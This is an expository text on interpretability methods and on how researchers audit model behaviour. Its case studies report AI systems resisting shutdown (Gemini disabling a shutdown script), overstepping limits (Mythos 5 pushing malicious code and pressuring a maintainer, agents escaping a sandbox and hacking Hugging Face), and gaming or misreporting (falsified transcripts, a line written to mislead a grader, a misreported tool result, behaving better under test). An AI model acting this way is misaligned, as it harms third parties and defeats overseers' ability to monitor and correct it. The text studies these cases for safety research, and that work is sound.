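Some hypotheses are about a model's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. One example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass a safety check and then behave worse in real use. Developers can look for signs of suspicion in what the model writes, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

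One of Anthropic's tests is whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after finding out that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against the model's real belief, they made three changes that should raise or lower such a belief and checked whether the NLA readings moved in the same direction. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language model found a reference to testing in any of the 50. This language model's verdicts agreed with two of the researchers' on 97% of a sample of descriptions.

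The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. Awareness of being tested appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

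Evaluations differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests. For the second change, the researchers therefore kept the prompts fixed and steered the model with a direction found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that did not. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the readings on all six evaluations tried, and steering away from it lowered them. However, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, which weakens this evidence. The readings may have reflected the added direction itself, whether or not the model was aware of being tested.

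For the third change, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound and wanted help interpreting the results. None of the eleven readings rose, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because the task stayed the same, this test comes closest to changing only how much the prompt looks like an evaluation.

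### The blackmail exception

On the blackmail test, the NLA readings were lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test. Claude's responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 random positions could easily miss the few sentences that mentioned a test. Sampling does not fully explain the result, because descriptions at tokens right next to those sentences also did not mention testing. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

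A reading also depends on the arbitrary rule that a transcript counts as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. If the chance were 1%, about 40% would. Taking more tokens from each transcript would raise the readings even if the model stayed the same.

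Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown that the readings tend to rise and fall with conditions that should affect the model's belief that it is in a test, but not how strong a belief any particular reading represents. They therefore use the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 26% does not mean that the model is 26% confident it is in a test, or that it believes so 26% of the time.

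### Belief or benchmark format

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the readings might reflect only how artificial or benchmark-like a prompt looks. This objection applies to all three changes, and some descriptions that counted as aware make it plausible. One referred to a "GPQA-style question". GPQA is a science benchmark, and a model could recognise its style without concluding that anyone was testing it.

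*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. A second probe's training data also included test items written as casual conversation and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, so format alone no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation.

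| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test item | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user request | 0% | 0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the layout, hardly affected the probe's output. The second probe's success shows that the activations contain information beyond format, but this probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Its conversational test items were opening lines from a single collection of dialogues, which a model may not represent as tests.

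Internal signals can also persist when rewording a prompt changes what the model says. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) rewrote prompts so that models became worse at saying whether they were being tested. One model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%, but a probe on its activations still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98. As with any probe, this does not show that the model used the information.

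A probe that labels a rewritten user request as an evaluation has mislabeled the request's source, but the label could still match what the model believes, since the model might mistake a real request for a test that it resembles. To separate belief from format, a researcher could keep the layout fixed and change only the evidence about who is asking, for instance by adding a believable reason why a real user needs the answer. If the probe's readings fell, format alone could not explain them.

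Safety testers can also measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, by comparing how it responds to test-like and realistic prompts. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and in a smaller replication with another model the gap was 65 points. Because both models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the gaps do not indicate how often ordinary models do so, but they show that the difference in behaviour can persist after every detectable mention of a test is removed from a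 model's reasoning.

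## What a passed test shows

Suppose removing a direction associated with Russian from Claude's activations reduces the share of Russian replies, and removing a random direction does not. Then the direction affects the language of the reply, at least on the prompts in the experiment. The result does not show that the direction represents a belief about the user, that nothing else causes the Russian replies, or that any particular reply would have been in English without the direction.

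### Three levels of claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, and evidence that answers a question at one level does not answer the corresponding question at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this hierarchy to interpretability, using a model that refuses harmful requests as its main example.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Claim it supports |
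|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | A probe predicts refusals on new prompts | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Patching, ablation or steering | Changes at this layer affect refusals on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model obeyed this request. Would it have refused if one activation had been different? | The same run with only that activation changed | This change would have made the model refuse this request |

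Patching, ablation and steering studies usually average over many prompts, so their evidence is at the second level. This evidence does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other components may be able to produce the same change. It also does not show that the effect would hold for a new jailbreak.

A counterfactual claim is harder to support because everything else in the original run must stay the same. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching does not meet this condition, because researchers change an activation without first working out which unobserved factors led to the original output. This seems too strict for a neural network. Given the same prompt, the network computes the same probabilities every time, so a researcher can change one activation and see exactly how the probabilities would have differed. The unobserved factor is the random draw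 that picks a word from those probabilities.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to keep that draw fixed. A model can sample a word by adding random Gumbel noise to every word's logit and choosing the highest total. The method infers noise that could have produced the observed text, then reuses it after the intervention. Suppose the first word of a reply could be English, with a logit of 2.0, or Russian, with a logit of 2.2. The noise adds 0.1 to the English word's logit and 0.3 to the Russian word's, so the Russian word wins by 2.5 to 2.1. Removing the Russian direction lowers the Russian logit by 0.3, which reduces the chance of a Russian reply from 55% to 48%. But with the same noise, the Russian word still wins by 2.2 to 2.1. The direction makes Russian replies more common, but this reply would have been in Russian without it.

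Researchers often word claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as going beyond what the method can show, for instance by saying that a component "encodes" something on the basis of a patching result. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the figure to 47%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on the classifications, and many researchers use "encodes" loosely, so the study measures how easily readers could be misled, not how many findings are wrong.

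### When other components compensate

Removing a component may barely change a model's output even if the component matters. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, although it was incomplete and varied between heads.

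The best-known case is in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the output. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

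Restoring activations gives a very different result for what appear to be the same three heads. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, copied the heads' activations from a clean run into a corrupted one and recovered about 96% of the normal behaviour. A researcher who had only removed the heads might have rejected a correct hypothesis about them.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. In the intact model, a backup that does nothing until the main heads are gone can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head. But the researcher must already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started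 from other groups of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components were already counteracting the removed one, and doubt that any of them takes over its role. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The smaller drop can look as if the later neuron is compensating for the loss, when it has only stopped subtracting.

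To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of the main signal in steps, in four models that were judging whether statements were true. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value and −1 for its value on the opposite statement, they predict that a later component contributes

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $a$ is the part that does not depend on the signal and a negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes it. A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. Ahmad and colleagues had picked directions connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not be typical.

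Both accounts imply that removing one component can lead researchers to underestimate its importance. Removing the suspected backups at the same time tests whether they hid the effect, and changing the signal gradually helps show whether they were dormant or already active.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched or steered activation can contain a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run, and the network may respond to it in ways it normally does not. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, produce such activations.

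They illustrate the danger with a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero. They add the average difference between class A and class B activations to a class B activation. This method is also commonly used to steer language models.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
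| Second class A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both class B examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B example after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network now classifies the class B example as class A, as the researcher would have predicted. But the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example.

Grant and colleagues check for this by moving the altered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class A activations. The sum returns to 0, so the effect depended on the unnatural part of the activation. This check can also mislead, because the nearest point is halfway between the two natural activations, and the network never produces that activation either. Checking which units became active is more direct in this example, but the result would be harder to interpret in a large model.

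The proposed remedy, for methods that learn which part of an activation to swap, adds a penalty during training when the patched activation is far from the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural, and the model gave the predicted answers no less often. In small artificial tasks, directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

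The penalty reduces the risk of using an abnormal route but does not remove it. It also discourages harmless changes, such as those that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations from natural ones and repeating the tests in different contexts, because an unnatural activation may have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another.

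### Directions chosen for their effect

Some methods search for a direction that produces the predicted answer. The most common, *distributed alignment search*, trains a direction until swapping the activation's value along it produces that answer. The search can succeed by combining two directions that the network never connects.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but no later layer reads this neuron. The false hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

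To see how a test could support this, write each activation as a pair of numbers, with gender first and grammatical number second. Let "the man" be (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" be (1, −0.5), where a negative second value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". The two activations differ by (2, 0). Swapping only along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(-1,-0.5) + \left[(2,0)\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}}\right]\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,0.5)$$

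and the model writes "the man are". The diagonal direction picks up the difference in gender and uses it to change the grammatical number. Swapping the whole activation gives (1, −0.5), and the verb correctly stays "is".

Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They found such features in trained models when testing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that predicting the effects of interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a mechanism to be correct.

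Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a closely related illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The activation along one of two directions differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other direction could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning that the activation along it is about the same on both prompts. Patching along a mixture of the two activates the dormant direction and so changes the output. To check for this, a researcher can remove the part of the mixture that later layers ignore and patch again. If the effect was an illusion, it should disappear, because the remaining part hardly differs between the prompts.

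Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects may still reveal causal structure in the network. This is reasonable for claims about what the network could do, but it does not support claims about how the network produced its answer on an ordinary prompt.

A more general check is to compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of swapping the entire activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

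For one set of film reviews, a direction trained in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the whole activation did. Standard training rewards larger effects, so Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole swap. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect just before the output. At some earlier positions, a trained direction moved the answer even though swapping the whole activation had no measurable effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such a result as evidence that the network uses that position.

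Swapping a direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, but this does not prove that the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for one direction in GPT-2, and swapping it reduced the logit difference by 141%, compared with 124% for the whole activation. Comparing the two effects shows how much of the effect the network produces by itself, but not whether the researcher has described the direction correctly.

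Directions taken from a feature label or an edited explanation do not come from this kind of training, but keeping only the strongest of many directions also selects for a large effect.

### The right place with the wrong description

A network can use a direction that researchers have labeled wrongly. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, but the honest examples are also more formal. Steering along the direction makes answers both more honest and more formal, so the result fits either label, "honesty" or "formality". Joshi and colleagues point out that a label depends on the examples the researcher compared. To distinguish the two labels, the researcher would need honest answers in casual language and dishonest ones in formal language.

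*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts the Dallas experiment as a direct test of an explanation. Few rival descriptions of the Texas features predict the answer "Sacramento".

### Testing many candidates

Each of these problems can let false hypotheses pass or make true ones fail, and the false passes matter more when most of the candidates are false. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 candidates were true, and the test passed 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, which is 16 true and 4 false. If the test instead passes 20% of the false ones, 16 true and 16 false hypotheses pass, so a hypothesis that has passed has only a 50% chance of being true.

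A 5% statistical threshold limits only the errors that come from chance, so the false-pass rate can exceed 5%. A parasite feature will pass almost every time, and collecting more samples only makes the result look more certain.

A second test helps if it fails in different ways from the first. Suppose it also passes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 16 true and 16 false hypotheses that passed the first test, about 13 true and 3 false ones would remain, so four in five would be right. If the second test passed the same false hypotheses as the first, all 16 of them would remain. Swapping the whole activation is therefore a much more useful second test than running the same search for a direction on more prompts.

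The required strictness depends on the source of the hypotheses. Each test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by

$$\frac{\text{pass rate for true hypotheses}}{\text{pass rate for false hypotheses}}$$

In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the ratio is 16, so the odds after a pass are 4 to 1. If a less reliable source supplied only 5 true hypotheses in every 100, about 4 true and 5 false hypotheses would pass the same test. The test would have to pass only about 1% of the false hypotheses to bring the odds back to 4 to 1.

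Assuming that 20 in 100 candidates are true may be optimistic for NLA descriptions of open models, because so few of the descriptions' checkable claims have any support. Researchers therefore have to put some of the effort they save with easily produced explanations into stricter tests.

### Checking results during the experiment

Researchers rarely fix every detail of a test in advance. They look at early results, try another layer, write more prompts like the ones that caused trouble, and stop when the answer seems clear. Each choice is sensible, but each makes it more likely that the test will pass by chance.

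The simplest protection is to run the final test on prompts that did not influence those choices. If the result leads to a revised hypothesis, testing it requires fresh prompts.

Asiaee's method protects against the errors of early stopping in a different way. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is 95% reliable if the researcher checks the results once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Someone who checks after every hundred runs and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals with a 95% probability of all containing the true average, so the researcher can check at any time and stop for any reason.

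The simplest sequence is wide. After 2,000 runs, it extends about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 3 for the same kind of interval at a fixed sample size. A tighter version uses imaginary bets against each possible value $m$ of the true average:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

$Y_t$ is the result of run $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of a bet, set using earlier results. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and $K_n(m)$ is the gambler's total after $n$ bets. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any $m$ for which the total has reached 20 units.

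The betting method works well when results vary little. Asiaee tested a set of 13 GPT-2 heads by restoring their activations and estimated a recovery of 97%. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, while the simple sequence needed 1,875.

The method also lets a researcher look for failures on purpose. If the researcher tries one kind of intervention twice as often as planned, each of its results counts half as much, so the average still describes the original plan. This can reveal failures sooner, but in one of Asiaee's experiments it doubled the number of runs needed to confirm a high score.

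These guarantees apply to one quantity chosen in advance. Testing 100 candidates therefore requires a correction, the simplest of which divides the permitted 5% error among them, leaving 0.05% for each. The guarantees also depend on which interventions the plan includes. One simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits agreed with the original in 99% of tests that swapped about a tenth of its units, but in only 69% of those that swapped about half. Asiaee's method can measure either figure reliably, but it cannot determine which one matters or whether the proposed mechanism is correct.

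### What makes a causal claim strong

Evidence is strongest when interventions with different weaknesses agree. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, recommends combining removal with restoration and removing any known backups. Barez and colleagues note that a proposed mechanism is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The tests therefore shouldn't be expected to agree completely, but a large conflict between them needs an explanation.

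Mueller and colleagues add that a mechanism should account for a wide range of inputs and explain little besides the behaviour in question. New prompts from the same template can show that a result was not luck, but the result may still depend on some feature of the template. Changing the wording, the subject and the task is a better test. The strongest predictions also contradict those of the main rival explanations.

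By these standards, the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas before naming Austin is fairly well supported, because both weakening and replacing the relevant features had the predicted effects. The swaps to places outside the United States that needed extra amplification are weaker evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer, because larger changes are more likely to produce activations that would never occur in the model by themselves.

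## How research teams organise the work

A team auditing a model usually starts with a transcript in which the model did something odd, and has only a vague idea why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to turn such ideas into precise questions, which is one reason they read NLA descriptions early in an investigation. They then discard most of the candidate hypotheses with quick methods and save the slow methods for the few that remain.

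### The tool result that Claude ignored

In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one transcript, a user asked Claude to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

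Several explanations fit this transcript. Claude may have worked out the answer before calling the tool and reported that answer regardless. It may have calculated the answer after receiving 492. It may also have intended to mislead a user who could not see the tool's output.

The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on this stored answer instead of the tool's result. The researchers then checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. When Claude produced its final answer, it attended to the tool's output, but more strongly to the stored answer.

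The graph does not use the NLA's text, so an invented detail in that text would be unlikely to appear in the graph. But the effects in the graph are estimates, and the researchers did not change the stored answer to see whether Claude's report would change too.

Activation patching could have tested this directly. A researcher would write a second problem of the same form with the answer 487, run Claude on both problems, and copy activations from the second run into the first. The copied activations would come from the tokens between the problem's last number and the tool call. The text of the tool call and its result, 492, would stay the same. The table shows what Claude should then report.

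| Change before the tool call | If Claude uses a stored answer | If Claude calculates again later |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the stored 491 with 487 | 487 | 491 |
| Remove the stored answer | 492 more often | 491 |
| Copy from another problem whose answer is 491 | 491 | 491 |

The last row is a control. If Claude reported anything other than 491 there, the patch would be disturbing more than the stored answer.

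The researcher should not copy activations at the problem's own numbers, because Claude could then calculate 487 afresh from the new numbers. But Claude may store the answer at the last number, which this patch would leave unchanged. To cover this possibility, the researcher could swap only the "ends in 91" features for "ends in 87" features at that token.

The team did not read the mentions of deception as a sign of a plan, because they appeared only at the token where Claude misreported the result. The lack of earlier mentions is fairly weak evidence that there was no plan, because NLA descriptions can omit even things Claude openly writes, as they did on the blackmail test.

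The researcher could edit the prompt so that the tool returns 491. The mentions of deception should then disappear. If they stayed, they would probably come from something else, such as the instruction about hidden outputs. The researcher could also tell Claude that the user can see the tool's output. Claude should then mention the conflict if it was exploiting the user's ignorance, but it might behave as before if it simply relied on its own answer.

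In another case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 would sometimes repeatedly give a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations kept arriving at 24. The team called this *answer thrashing*. Before using NLA descriptions, they already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and the descriptions then helped them trace the behaviour to the training data. Researchers who already favour an explanation can easily find support for it among the many claims in an NLA description, so they need to check such readings more strictly than readings that suggest a new idea.

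### Ordering methods by cost

A full investigation that moves from cheap methods to expensive ones might go like this:

1. Read the transcript, including any written reasoning, and list the explanations it suggests.
2. Run an NLA or another readable tool on selected tokens, and add any new explanations.
3. Screen the list by looking for claims that recur at nearby tokens, editing the prompt, and estimating effects from gradients.
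4. Patch, ablate or steer to test the few candidates that remain, with controls and on new prompts.

Teams have to select which tokens to describe because NLA descriptions are long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, roughly the practical limit, would take about 5 million tokens of output for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues often audit longer transcripts. They also consider NLAs too compute-intensive to run on everything a model writes during training, though probes and sparse autoencoders might require little enough compute.

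A random selection of tokens can easily miss the important part of a response. If the relevant passage takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, 50 tokens chosen at random will all fall outside it about 60% of the time. Researchers do better to choose the tokens where the odd behaviour occurs and those leading up to it, but then they examine only the parts of the transcript that already looked suspicious. Including a few random tokens from elsewhere gives some protection against this.

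Screening could also spare researchers some steering experiments. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic presents these notes as preliminary results. Researchers could use the prediction to rank candidate features, but they would still need to run the steering test.

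The order also depends on which tools a team already has. Attribution graphs take a lot of work if the team first has to train a transcoder, but a team with a working transcoder can draw these graphs early. It often makes sense to edit the prompt before using any tool that works on the model's internals.

### Google DeepMind's simplest-first approach

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made this preference for simple methods a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complicated environments and long written reasoning. The team now starts with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and turns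 to more complex methods only if these fail.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates the policy with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. A message warned that the next such command would shut it down before it had finished the problems. The model could disable the shutdown script in the terminal, and sometimes did, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

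The researchers read Gemini's reasoning instead of using internal tools, which would have taken substantial resources on such a large model. The reasoning seemed confused because Gemini could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers then changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took absolute priority, and stopped investigating when the model always complied.

The experiment shows that the behaviour depended on the instructions, and it rules out a determination to avoid shutdown at any cost. Whether Gemini was only confused is less clear, because a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also follow a more forceful instruction. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by removing the conflict without adding emphasis, for instance by telling the model that it did not need to finish the problems.

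The team validates its work with *proxy tasks*, objective tasks that show whether a project is making progress towards its real goal. When the goal is to understand a behaviour, the task can be to make a falsifiable prediction, such as which prompt changes will stop the behaviour. CHIVE, a large version of such a task, found that internal tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits.

The team adopted this policy partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to improve measures such as reconstruction error, and learned little about whether they were useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that when the team tried them on practical tasks, they were good for generating explanations that nobody had expected, but probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which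 concept they wanted to detect or change. This supports using autoencoder features to generate hypotheses and simpler methods to test them.

Exploratory projects at Google DeepMind get about two weeks to show some sign of success. Researchers then look for an objective task that can confirm their findings. If they need more time, the team recommends extending the deadline only once. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, trying features, probes and steering until an explanation emerges. Lindsey values objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful along the way. Free exploration may produce ideas that a deadline would cut off, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that the largest discoveries may come from it. But researchers who explore freely also run many informal tests without counting them, which makes a final test on new prompts more important.

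### Anthropic's turn to root causes

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. By December 2026 it was focusing more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims now include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

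Models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will find fewer of the right explanations by reading transcripts and will have to use tools that examine the model's internals earlier, despite the extra effort.

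Another reason is that the number of incidents to investigate is growing. As Lindsey notes, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation drove its decisions. A tool with readable output can suggest answers to the first question, but answering the second requires changing the situation and running the model again.

### Investigating real incidents

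Research teams have to find an incident before they can explain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

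Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases but no others as serious. This search also ran the less demanding check first, and it had the same weakness, since Claude never reviewed transcripts that the first scan failed to flag.

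In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a separate incident in its own tests, where it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

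In its reasoning, the model said that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, which was a possible explanation for its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

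If Mythos 5 attacked mainly because it believed the targets were simulated, it should rarely attack in situations where it says that real people would be harmed. It often attacks in those situations, which is evidence against its stated reason, though what it says when asked may differ from what it believed while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

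Researchers need safe copies of such tests partly because they need many runs. With 9 cases in 43 (21%), the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. They would need almost 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves a rate of 21%. Rarer behaviours, such as the attack on the maintainer, would require more runs.

In other incidents, investigators cannot run the model at all. Also in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

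The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Tools that examine the model's internals might have provided evidence which the agents could not edit, but using them requires access to the model. A developer that wants to test explanations after an incident therefore needs to keep the model's parameters and the exact prompts and tool outputs.

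### Tool readings in published audits

Audits before a model's release sometimes include an intervention. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on the company's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

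This experiment supports the claim that recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour. Reading the model's activations alone could not have supported that claim. The 8% is harder to interpret, since steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and can change behaviour in other ways. In the later audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers applied similar steering at increasing strengths on nine safety tests. Before steering, the model showed clear signs of awareness on three of them. On those three, both the NLA readings of awareness and the model's open remarks about testing decreased steadily as the steering got stronger.

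Other interpretations are supported only by NLA descriptions. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and intended the line to mislead it, but the model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor this intention.

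In a follow-up experiment on Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that editing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give more odd numbers. This showed that a representation of reward can affect an answer even when the model doesn't mention reward. But the experiment used a different model and task, so it did not test why Mythos Preview added the line. A more direct test would be to tell Mythos Preview that a person will read the whole script, then check whether it adds the line less often.

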